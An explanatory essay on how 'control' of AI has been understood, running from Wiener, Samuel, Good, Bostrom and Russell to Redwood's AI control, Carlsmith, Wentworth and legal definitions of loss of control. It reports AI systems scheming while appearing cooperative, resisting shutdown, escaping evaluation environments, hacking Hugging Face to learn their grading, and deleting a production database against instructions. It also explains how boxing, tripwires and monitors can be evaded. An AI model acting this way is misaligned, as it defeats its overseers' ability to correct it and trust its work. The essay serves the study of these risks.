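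Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Slave owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and he wrote that the dominance Butler foresaw would come nearer as machines came to operate at a higher level. This argument does not depend on speed or careless instructions, but it is much weaker than the argument about purposes, because a Greek slave had interests of his own to pursue and Wiener had not shown that a machine would have any.

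### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM answered in *Science* that September, in an article he called a refutation. He was well placed to do so, having written a famous checkers program that learned from its own games. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves the core of his reply:

1. A machine is not a genie, and it has no will.
2. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or else "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified.
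3. So, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in.
4. Anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that people are as mechanical as machines and that human will is an illusion.

The public heard this as reassurance. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM experts say electronic brains pose no threat of taking over man's world.

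Whether Samuel's premises justify the headline depends on what "put in" means. The ambiguity in his reply is in that phrase, not in "control". Samuel had put a scoring method and a learning procedure into his program, but not the particular moves with which it beat people. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the instructions, his claim is true but not very comforting, because programmers can't foresee everything that follows. The claim would be comforting if "put in" covered only what the programmer foresaw or wanted, but Samuel's own program is a counterexample to that version.

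The phrase "subsidiary intentions" has the same weakness. The bottle factory's "intention" to keep making bottles in a falling market is subsidiary in Samuel's sense, because it follows from the owner's instruction by rules the owner approved, even though it bankrupts him.

Wiener had never based his warning on machines having a will of their own. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) quotes Wiener as holding in 1952 that the dangers of machines came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any independent will. The two men had therefore agreed all along on the first of Samuel's premises.

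### What remains of the dispute

Chalmers's test is to see what the two would still disagree about if neither could use the troublesome words, here "control", "will" and "put in". They could both accept that a program can beat its author at checkers, and that each of its moves follows from its instructions and its experience. Wiener made this combination the theme of *God and Golem, Inc* (preface dated 1963). He asked whether a creator can play a "significant game with his own creature", and used Samuel's program as an example of a creature that learns. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* draws out the conditions under which the creature can win. The possible moves must be knowable, there must be a clear way to score them, and the player must be able to adjust its play towards higher scores. A machine can meet all three conditions even if everything it does comes from its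 designer.

One disagreement remains, about whether people will give machines tasks in which a mistake does irreversible harm before anyone notices. Wiener thought this was a serious danger. None of Samuel's premises is relevant to it, because even a machine without a will can be too fast to stop. The prediction is at least as much about people as about machines. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

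By 1981 Samuel thought that experience had settled the question. He called Wiener's later preoccupation with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. That is reasonable evidence about the computers of those twenty years, but poorer evidence about machines that can outperform their owners at most tasks, because nobody had one. Samuel also observed that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he underestimated what computers would become, which weakens Samuel's criticism of him for worrying later.

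They would also still disagree about whether more intelligent machines are harder to keep obedient. Samuel has a strong reply to the analogy with slaves, which is that a machine has no reason to resent its owner if it has no interests of its own. But a machine can come into conflict with its owner without resentment. A program told to make as many bottles as possible in a factory will make fewer if somebody switches it off, so if it can work this out, it has a reason to prevent it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expects sufficiently capable machines with fixed objectives to acquire resources and defend themselves against interference in this way. Samuel would have had to call that a subsidiary intention too. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given machine would do it, and in 1960 there was no suitable machine to test.

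Samuel also raised the question of whether human will is itself mechanical. Philosophers still argue over it, but neither answer would help the factory owner decide when to stop.

Much of the exchange was therefore a misunderstanding, although "put in" and "will" caused more of it than "control" did. The remaining disagreement was substantial, but Samuel's article is a poor guide to it because he spent his effort arguing against a claim that Wiener had not made.

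### Good's docile machine

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that there would be an "explosion" once a machine could design better machines. People would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

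I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better ones. Good called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to Gizmodo, people who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition. They also leave out the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

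Under the 1959 wording the machine must have the right aims, whereas under the 1965 wording its owners must have command of it, which they get in stages. The machine must first obey in one respect, by honestly answering a question about itself, and its owners then use the answer to secure its obedience in everything else. But a machine with other plans would have a reason to give bad advice, and owners less intelligent than the machine might not see what was wrong with the advice. Good's proposal works if checking the advice is much easier than producing it, as with the way out of a maze. If the owners have to take the advice on trust, they need to have solved the control problem before they ask.

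### Bostrom's two families of methods

The philosopher Nick Bostrom titled a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) "The control problem". He described it as a principal–agent problem, a term economists use for relationships such as employment. One party (the principal) needs another (the agent) to act on its behalf, but the agent may have different interests. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide written for an online reading group, explains that Bostrom saw two such problems in any project to build a superintelligence. The people funding the project need its developers to do what they want, which is an old problem with familiar remedies, such as contracts and audits. The developers then need the AI to do what the developers want. Watching how the AI behaves is not enough to solve this second problem, because an AI with other aims might behave well for as long as it was too weak to get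 away with anything else.

*On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) quotes a version of the problem from the book in which a project's sponsor must ensure that the superintelligence it gets realises the sponsor's goals. Control here means command by the sponsor. Neither principal–agent problem includes citizens who object to the sponsor's goals. One reader of the guide, a political scientist, complained in the comments that the participants kept writing "we" and "our", and pointed out that politics always includes a "them".

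Bostrom divided the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Danaher's post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) goes through the four methods of motivation selection, and the reading guide covers the methods of capability control.

| Method | What the developers do | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability control** | | |
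| Boxing | Keep the AI's contact with the outside world to a minimum | A useful AI needs some contact, and small leaks are hard to stop |
| Incentives | Arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest | The AI may find a way to take the reward without cooperating |
| Stunting | Limit the AI's abilities or the information it receives | A strong AI may infer a great deal from very little |
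| Tripwires | Test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a line | The AI may suspect a test |
| **Motivation selection** | | |
| Direct specification | Program the AI with the right rules or goals | Rules are vague and have unforeseen results |
| Domesticity | Give the AI aims that confine it to a narrow range of activity | Its idea of "narrow" may differ from ours |
| Indirect normativity | Give the AI a procedure for working out what it should value | A small error in the procedure could be disastrous |
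| Augmentation | Start with a mind whose motives are good, such as a person's, and make it more intelligent | Flaws may grow along with the intelligence |

Rudnick illustrates the difference between the two families with a parasitic fungus that makes infected ants climb and bite down on a leaf, where the fungus grows out of their bodies. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains. It seems to move the ant's body without giving the ant any wish to bite, so Rudnick classes it as capability control.

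Most of Bostrom's methods are harder to classify than the fungus. Incentives leave the AI's abilities unchanged and change only which actions benefit it, yet Bostrom counts them as capability control. Tripwires restrict nothing until the AI crosses one, so until then they are closer to control as checking. The standard example of domesticity is an "oracle", an AI whose only goal is to answer questions correctly and which is content to stay in its box. An oracle is therefore controlled through both its motivation and its confinement. Danaher warns that the goal might conflict with the confinement, because being sure of a correct answer could require enormous resources.

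Bostrom's chapter uses "control" to cover restricting an AI, inspecting it and giving it good aims. Locks and off switches are therefore only half of the control problem. Giving an AI good aims counts as a way of controlling it, even though someone might say that a well-meaning AI would not need to be controlled.

Rudnick uses the term more narrowly, assuming that solving the control problem means being able to limit what a superintelligence can do. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that people could give an AI an instruction while it was still weak, and that it would keep the instruction as it grew. Rudnick denies that this would be control. The dispute is largely verbal. If an AI still followed an instruction from thirty years ago that its makers could no longer change, the two sides could agree on all of those facts and differ only over what to call the situation.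 But Rudnick's stricter usage highlights a practical problem, which is that the makers would have got what they asked for but could not revise it if they changed their minds.

Other critics thought the problem easy. The reading guide quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who considered this an engineering problem and expected people to reprogram AIs that made decisions they didn't approve of. Both critics used "control" to mean command, as Bostrom did, but expected it to be easier to keep. Part of the reply to Clegg is Wiener's point that a switch is no use to someone who doesn't know it is time to use it. Kelly doubted that an AI would ever lock its programmers out, because he thought it very unlikely that one would reprogram itself. That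 is a claim about how AIs will behave, so defining "control" more carefully would not test it.

The guide itself also argues that capability controls such as boxing, stunting and tripwires hold an AI back without offering a safe way to use its full abilities. While one developer keeps a superintelligence in a box, a less careful developer may release a different one. On this view, capability control mostly delays the problem, although the guide accepts that a boxed AI might do enough useful work to improve the situation.

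### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell gave his book *Human Compatible* (2019) the subtitle "AI and the Problem of Control", but he proposed to solve the problem almost entirely through the machine's aims. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, summarises the argument. AI researchers have usually built machines that pursue whatever objective people give them. Outside the laboratory, people can hardly ever state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will resist correction. Wiener's advice was to be sure of the purpose before starting the machine. Russell doubts that anyone can be, so he wants the machine to be unsure as well. He suggests three principles:

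1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed in 2017 that this uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of old papers. It assigns a 60% chance that its owner wants them gone, which would be worth 10 units to her, and a 40% chance that she treasures them and would lose 10 units. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot announces its plan and leaves her free to switch it off, she will allow the plan when she wants the papers gone and stop it when she doesn't. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, so the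 robot does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

In general, if U is the unknown value of the action to the owner, waiting for her decision is worth the expected value of whichever is greater, U or 0. This is never less than the value of acting at once or of doing nothing, but it can be equal. A robot that was certain she wanted the papers gone would expect 10 units whether it waited or acted, so it would gain nothing by keeping the switch available. Russell therefore describes the incentive only as "non-negative".

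The result also assumes that the owner decides correctly. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, perhaps because she is tired or hasn't looked at the papers, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot becomes 95% sure that she wants the papers gone, waiting is better only if *e* is below 5%. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as they are here, the robot defers only if it thinks its owner is less likely to be wrong than itself. As it learns more about what she wants, she therefore has to make fewer mistakes for it to keep waiting for her.

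Whether that is a loss of control depends on what "control" means. If it means having a switch that works, the owner loses control when the robot is most confident. If it means that the owner gets what she wants, she has lost nothing as long as the robot's confidence is justified. Russell uses the word in both ways. He proposes machines that are "controllable, and deferential to humans", and he also wants them to serve preferences that people may be unable to put into words. The two aims coincide while the machine is uncertain, but they can diverge once it is certain.

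Russell acknowledges other gaps. A machine that learns from behaviour has to decide what to do when people want different things, including when some want to do harm. It may also find it easier to change people's preferences than to satisfy them. He argues that something similar already happens on social media, where programs that select content to maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable. An owner whose robot had talked her out of caring about her papers would never try to switch it off, and every calculation above would favour the robot.

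Russell also compares his approach with the principal–agent problem in economics, and notes that a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. He agrees with Samuel about this, but still expects people to lose control of machines built in the usual way.

### From "control" to "alignment"

Over the next few years "alignment" largely replaced "the control problem" as the name for this work. "Alignment" was already in use when Bostrom's book came out. In November 2014 Russell wrote on the website Edge that the field should aim for intelligence provably aligned with human values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published a research agenda that year titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

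Paul Christiano, an influential researcher in the field, at first used the older term, "control". In the mid-2010s he wrote a blog called *AI Control*, much of it about how to train capable systems that would try to help the people using them. He later renamed it *AI Alignment*. In an April 2018 post, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, he explained that he had been following Bostrom's usage and had changed it after some people expressed concern about "the control problem". Yudkowsky had raised one such concern on the wiki Arbital, writing that the phrase sounded adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it.

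Christiano thought the two terms also differed slightly in meaning. He understood the control problem as how to cope with the possibility that an AI's preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment is one approach to that problem: avoiding the difference in the first place. It leaves out methods such as putting the AI in a very secure box. The field's new name therefore excluded half of Bostrom's list. A box counted as a partial solution to the control problem in 2014 but fell outside alignment as Christiano defined it in 2018.

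The term "alignment" soon became ambiguous. Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it misunderstands its instructions or makes mistakes in carrying them out. He acknowledged that others used the word more broadly, and Yudkowsky, writing on Arbital, applied it to the whole task of building advanced AI whose effects are good. A researcher who reports progress on alignment may mean either. As companies began to use the word for making chatbots polite and helpful, Yudkowsky took to calling his own concern "notkilleveryoneism".

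*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* argues that "control" is overloaded. It separates Wiener's question, whether a machine will do what its designer intended, from the social critics' question of whose needs the technology serves. The essay contrasts Wiener's fables, which take the designer's point of view, with the story of Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop who can't afford security software and has no time to learn about the free alternatives. Her laptop is compromised step by step until it records her through its camera and microphone without her knowledge. Nobody designed the laptop to fail her, but the people who shaped computer security had armies and large organisations in mind. The essay suggests that the two conceptions of control appeal to audiences that may never be reconciled. Talking about alignment doesn't remove the difficulty, because a system can be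 aligned with its developer or operator and still not serve Jessica's needs.

The change of name also freed the term "AI control" for other uses. In 2023 another group of researchers adopted it for a programme that assumes the AI's aims may be bad. As a result, Christiano's old blog and the group's papers use the term for nearly opposite strategies.

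## AI control: safety that does not rely on the AI's motives

A group at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, gave "AI control" its new meaning. *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that Redwood coined the term in December 2023, but Christiano had already used it on his blog with a different meaning. In Redwood's sense, a developer's safeguards count as control if they would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the AI were trying to cause them.

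Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* proposes control as a standard for AI companies. The main concern is "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues power for its own ends while appearing to cooperate. Because a scheming AI would also behave well in tests, Redwood asks what an AI could get away with if it were scheming. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, describes the approach in his talk *AI Control* (2024) as reducing the risk of catastrophe "by assuming misalignment".

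The assumption is for planning. A bank can require two signatures on large payments without accusing its clerks of theft. Redwood makes a similar comparison with security-conscious companies, which plan as if some employees were compromised because they can't ensure that none are.

### What the definition covers

The definition concerns what would happen if the AI tried to do harm, which may be very different from how it actually behaves. An AI that tried every day to copy itself out of the company's servers would be controlled if it had almost no chance of succeeding, while a well-meaning AI with unlimited access to those servers would not be, even if it never did any damage. Redwood also counts catching an AI in the act as a success if this happens before a catastrophe.

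The chance of a catastrophe caused by scheming is the chance that the AI is scheming multiplied by the chance that the safeguards would fail against a schemer. Alignment work reduces the first probability, and control work reduces the second. Redwood thinks the second is easier to estimate because it depends on the AI's abilities rather than its motives. But it warns that if tests put the second probability below 1%, the true figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, since the testers may have missed something. If there were a 20% chance that the AI was scheming, the overall risk would be 1% to 4%, whereas the test results would imply less than 0.2%.

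The definition does not specify which outcomes are unacceptable, or to whom. *Subtypes of Control in AI Alignment* (2025) distinguishes cases by who is harmed and whether the user intended the harm. An AI agent that manages a landlord's accounts might steal from him, from his tenants against his wishes, or from his tenants on his orders. Redwood's standard is about AIs that work against the people running them, so it does not cover theft on the landlord's orders. The post predicts that users will pay mainly for protection against harm to themselves. Somebody else would have to provide protection against harm that users order.

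AI control also assumes that somebody is already in charge. *A Brief Explanation of AI Control* describes a setting in which people "have control over the model's inputs", the use of its outputs and the servers it runs on, and worry that the model may escape. There, "control" means command of the equipment, while the "AI control" of the title means the safeguards that protect that command. If the servers belong to a dictator, successful AI control keeps the AI working for the dictator. If citizens object that they have no say over a company's model, AI control does not give them one. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026), which argues for making AI systems easier to override, acknowledges that this raises a separate governance question about who has the authority to override them.

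### How capable the AI can be

Redwood states that its approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs" and describes three levels of capability. An AI is very dangerous if, without countermeasures, it could cause an existential catastrophe. It is transformatively useful if it could greatly reduce the risk from later AIs, perhaps by making research 30 times faster. It is uncontrollable if no practical safeguards could prevent it from causing a catastrophe. Redwood expects companies to reach the first two levels before the third, which would leave a period in which control is both necessary and possible. That period would end because control relies on people and on weaker AIs that they trust, which can't keep up with an AI that is too far ahead of them.

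Redwood argues there is less need to hurry past this period than one might think. Suppose making all existing safety work obsolete would take 30 years of ordinary research, and setting up the safeguards takes three months. An AI that makes research 30 times faster would finish in a year, or 15 months including setup. An AI that makes it 3,000 times faster would finish the research in a few days, but setup would still take three months. The faster AI would therefore save about a year, but it might be much harder to control.

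It is hard to say how long the period will last. CSET thought it unclear whether progress would favour the safeguards or the AIs trying to get round them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. This suggests that safeguards which depend on monitoring will become less reliable unless developers find replacements, though it doesn't show that current systems are uncontrollable.

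### How it differs from older kinds of control

| | Engineering control | Bostrom's capability control | AI control | Control as checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is under control | A quantity, such as a temperature | What an AI is able to do | What an AI can bring about while in use | A record or a piece of work |
| Resistance | Disturbances, which do not plan | An AI, possibly a superintelligence | An AI that may be hiding its aims | Mistakes and fraud |
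| Success | The quantity stays near its target | The AI cannot do serious harm | The AI does useful work and no unacceptable outcome occurs | Faults come to light |

If a heating system copes with 99 nights out of 100, its owner can expect it to do about as well next winter, because the weather doesn't depend on the state of the thermostat. A similar record is weaker evidence that an AI will behave safely in future, because the AI might have chosen to misbehave in the one task out of 100 that mattered. Resistance from AI systems is no longer only a theoretical concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

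Bostrom's capability control is more similar to AI control, because it also restricts an AI regardless of what the AI wants. The main difference is the goal of AI control, which CSET defines as getting useful work out of AI agents even when they intentionally misbehave. Sealing an AI in a box or switching it off would prevent nearly all harm, but AI control has to leave the AI enough freedom to be worth running.

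Checking is one means of AI control, but the two have different standards of success. A railway that inspects one ticket in ten will miss most fare dodgers on any given day and can tolerate the lost revenue. A developer who reviewed one action in ten would have a 90% chance of missing a single harmful action, and one might be enough to cause serious harm. If the harm required 20 separate actions, the chance of missing all of them would fall to about 12%. Whether a given amount of checking achieves control therefore depends on how much damage the AI could do before anyone looked.

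A company that restricts an AI without checking on it may not notice when it loses control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of the environments in which companies were evaluating them. Ritika Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the companies tightened their restrictions quickly, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not improved as fast. Her title distinguishes containment from control, whereas in Redwood's terminology, containment that reliably held would be a form of control. She and Redwood could therefore agree that detection is needed, yet disagree about whether a company that reliably contains its AI also controls it.

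### Options and motivations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "control" more broadly, for shaping either what an AI wants or what options it has. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, he supposes that an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the AI's motivations, which affect how it values its options, or by changing the options themselves.

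Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, a failed attempt at −20 and continued cooperation at 10. If escape has a 30% chance of success, trying has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16, so the AI tries. If stronger safeguards cut the chance to 20%, the expected value falls to 4, and the AI cooperates. The developers could also keep the original safeguards and offer the AI something that raises the value of cooperation to 20. Carlsmith counts both as option control. Motivation control would instead reduce the AI's desire to escape.

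The example also shows how option control differs from AI control. This AI has been deterred, but it is not controlled in Redwood's sense, because an escape attempt would still have a 20% chance of success. Deterrence depends on the AI's motives. If it valued escape at 200 instead of 100, trying would be worth 24 and it would try again. Redwood's standard is stricter because it is supposed to hold whatever the AI wants.

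Carlsmith divides restrictions on rogue options into those that limit the AI's capabilities and those that strengthen its environment. The environment includes oversight, which he compares to prison guards, and fixed barriers, which he compares to prison bars. He explains that alignment researchers traditionally distrusted such methods because a superintelligence might use strategies that people could not anticipate or recognise as they happened. Bostrom wrote of keeping a superintelligence in a box that "sooner or later, it will out". Carlsmith thinks option control is most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and that anyone building a superintelligence will probably also need a mature science of motivation control.

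In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) defines success at motivation control as giving the AI motives good enough to prevent rogue behaviour even when restrictions have failed and going rogue would work. Carlsmith also calls this "control", though it is almost the reverse of Redwood's standard, which requires the safeguards to be good enough even when the AI's motives are bad.

### Rival, complement or umbrella

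Researchers have used "control" to mean something separate from alignment, a part of alignment, or a category that includes it. According to AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, a glossary for newcomers, people sometimes used "AI control" as a rough synonym for "AI alignment". Others use it for every method of preventing dangerous behaviour, with alignment as the part that concerns the AI's values. *Subtypes of Control in AI Alignment* instead treats control as one facet of alignment. Carlsmith counts training an AI to accept being shut down as "control", but Redwood would class it as alignment.

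Most recent accounts present alignment and control as complements. CSET calls alignment the first line of defence and control the second, and Mary Phuong's *AI Control* describes them as the two main technical approaches to misaligned AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines alignment with isolated test environments, safeguards that block some requests, and monitoring. The textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes control as dealing with the consequences of an AI's bad preferences "after the fact". This is slightly misleading, because developers have to put safeguards in place before the AI acts.

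Control and alignment are complements, but they can still compete for money and researchers. Redwood argued that control deserved at least about as much investment as alignment, and that it was much more tractable than alignment for reducing the risk from scheming over the following eight years. It also complained that researchers had often conflated the two, so control had received too little attention.

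*Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"*, a forum post from May 2023, tried to clear up the confusion some months before Redwood introduced its definition. It defines control as tools that do not directly change how an AI decides, such as monitoring, capability limits and a kill switch, and alignment as methods that do change it. The post shows that either can exist without the other. A drug addict whose parents force him into rehab is misaligned but under control, while a successful adult who keeps her own bank account is aligned but out of her parents' control.

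The examples are less clear than the definitions. In one, Superman is both aligned and under control because he encourages people to implant a kryptonite kill switch in him. People then have control only because he agreed to it, so their control depends on his motives, which were supposed to be a matter of alignment. The example of the adult with the bank account has a different problem. Her parents have no right to run her finances, so calling her independence "loss of control" treats a question of authority as a safety failure.

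### Wentworth's objection

The best-known criticism of AI control accepts Redwood's definition but disputes how much control matters. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that scheming by early powerful AIs accounts for only a small part of the risk. In his simplified model, the main danger comes from superintelligence, and early AIs matter mostly because companies will ask them how to make superintelligence safe.

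In Wentworth's typical disaster, an early AI that isn't scheming produces "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't test it safely, because the only real test is to build a superintelligence. Its researchers believe they have a solution, go ahead, and find out too late that they were mistaken. Or the AI flatters the researchers with clever arguments that their favourite ideas will work. The safeguards could meet Redwood's standard throughout, because the AI never tried to cause harm, but control in the sense of checking fails. Good's plan to ask a docile machine for advice has the same weakness.

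Shlegeris replied in the comments that this was a reasonable account of the programme's limitations, but not a convincing reason to give it less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought it clearly worthwhile to stop early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale. He added that AI control includes getting useful research out of AIs that are scheming, though Redwood had studied this less. He considered getting good research out of AIs that aren't scheming valuable too, but did not count it as control. In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research* he wrote that AI control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be".

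Another commenter applied the model with a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence, assuming money was equally effective against either. He concluded that both kinds of research deserve billions of dollars, but his numbers support Wentworth's view of what to fund first. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Doubling the odds of surviving superintelligence would raise this to about 1.8%, whereas doubling the odds of surviving early AI would raise it to only about 0.95%. Control would become an equally good investment once the risk from superintelligence had fallen to about 10%. The result would change if control were much cheaper, as Redwood believes, or if early AIs that escaped made it harder to deal with superintelligence later.

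Very little of this dispute is about the word "control", since Wentworth quotes Redwood's definition and uses the word as Redwood does. Without using the word, both sides could agree that safeguards against a scheming AI do not make an honest AI's research correct. Wentworth expects a research programme to address the largest sources of risk, while Shlegeris expects it to deal with one serious source well. The remaining disagreement is factual. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he expected scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, that Shlegeris expected the opposite, and that they had not yet debated this.

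Some critics had other objections. One feared that preventing small disasters would leave people less alarmed about large ones. Another thought that building a vast surveillance system to extract work from unwilling AIs might be a moral horror. A supporter replied that the methods he had in mind did little to the AIs except frustrate any wish to take over. This last disagreement is about what people may do to an AI that has interests, so defining "control" would not settle it.

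The events of 2026 gave each side some evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They report that the AI safety community saw such incidents largely as a crisis for alignment. The safeguards also failed against agents that were trying to get past them, the kind of failure Redwood had wanted companies to prepare for. But the agents were trying to learn how they were being graded, which is closer to Wentworth's worry about AIs that learn to satisfy their evaluators than to a secret plan to seize power.

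## Control in law and policy: oversight, checks and "loss of control"

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the hacking of Hugging Face as a loss-of-control incident. It probably was one under the wording of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, because people had failed to direct the agents reliably, but probably not under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the companies were soon able to tighten their restrictions. The difference matters because a legal definition can decide what a company has to test for or report.

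### Four definitions and one deleted archive

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to "clear out the old customer files". The agent has permission to delete files. It takes "old" to mean more than a year old, and deletes records the company still needs. It hides nothing and would stop if told to, but nobody is watching and there is no backup. Has the company lost control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody is in control of an AI and regaining control is impossible or enormously expensive. The deletion does not meet this definition because the manager can still stop the agent and take away its permissions, even though the files are gone for good. The report treats present-day cases of AI doing something unintended as a separate problem of reliability. For a loss of control to occur, an AI would need abilities that could undermine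 human control, a tendency to use them, and a position that gave it the opportunity.

The safety chapter of the EU code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets a much lower threshold for loss of control ("GPAI" is general-purpose AI). It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, even temporarily. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that products already on sale could meet this definition. Their example is a coding AI that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. They did not think this would count under the 2025 edition of the international report, because control was easy to regain.

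The agent in the customer-files case didn't disobey any instruction, so whether people could "reliably direct" it depends on what it would have done with a clearer one. If it would have deleted the right files 99 times out of 100 when told to "delete everything from before 2015", the manager could direct it but gave a poor order. If it would still often have deleted the wrong files, she couldn't direct it. We can't tell which is true from a single deletion. The code also addresses systemic risks, which have a significant effect on the EU market, so one company's lost records would at most be evidence of such a risk.

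California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) uses "loss of control" without defining it. The law covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and one kind is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The deletion injured nobody, so it falls outside this category whatever "loss of control" means. But if the files had been a hospital's allergy records and a patient had died as a result, lawyers would have to argue over whether an agent that followed its instructions was out of control.

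SB 53 also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk" as a critical safety incident. The harm must include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, from an incident in which the model does one of several listed things. One of these is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which an obedient agent does not do. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lost equity value does not count as property damage, so even a collapse in the company's share price would not help to reach the threshold.

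The same section of SB 53 uses "control" in two more ways. Companies "under common control" have the same owner, and a model that tricks its developer may "subvert the controls", meaning the developer's safeguards. The word therefore means ownership, command and safeguards within two pages, and the section doesn't indicate which of these "loss of control" refers to.

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Of the four definitions, this one fits the deletion best, because the agent acted by itself, nobody was checking, and the result was unintended. The main doubt is whether the deletion was "potentially catastrophic",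 because the definition does not specify for whom. Losing its customer records could put a small company out of business with little effect on anyone else.

| Text | Who loses control | Of what | Must the AI resist? | Does the deletion count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | The definition does not require it, but the discussion is about AIs that undermine oversight | No |
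| EU code | "Humans" | The ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Only as evidence, if clear instructions would also have failed |
| SB 53 | Unstated for "loss of control"; the developer or user for "evading" | A frontier model | Unstated for "loss of control"; "evading" suggests that it must | No, unless somebody is hurt |
| RAND | Whoever is responsible for oversight | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | No | Arguably yes |

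The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a system diverging from "authorized constraints" so far that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. Nobody can revert the deletion, but the agent was authorised to delete files. The definition in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, lists seven kinds of behaviour, including operating beyond the scope that people intended. The agent plausibly did that when it deleted the files.

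Most of this dispute is about words. Without the phrase "loss of control", everyone could agree that the manager could have stopped the agent and that the agent did not do what she wanted. They might still disagree about whether the agent's developer should have to report the deletion, but that is a question about companies' duties.

Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on one clear definition. Stix and colleagues see a similar need, and warn that vagueness could lead officials to raise false alarms over minor malfunctions and to miss early warnings of serious ones. But a single definition may not suit every purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the international report's wording because it limits emergency planning to catastrophes. Someone testing a model before release needs a wider definition, since early signs of trouble may be as small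 as a few deleted files.

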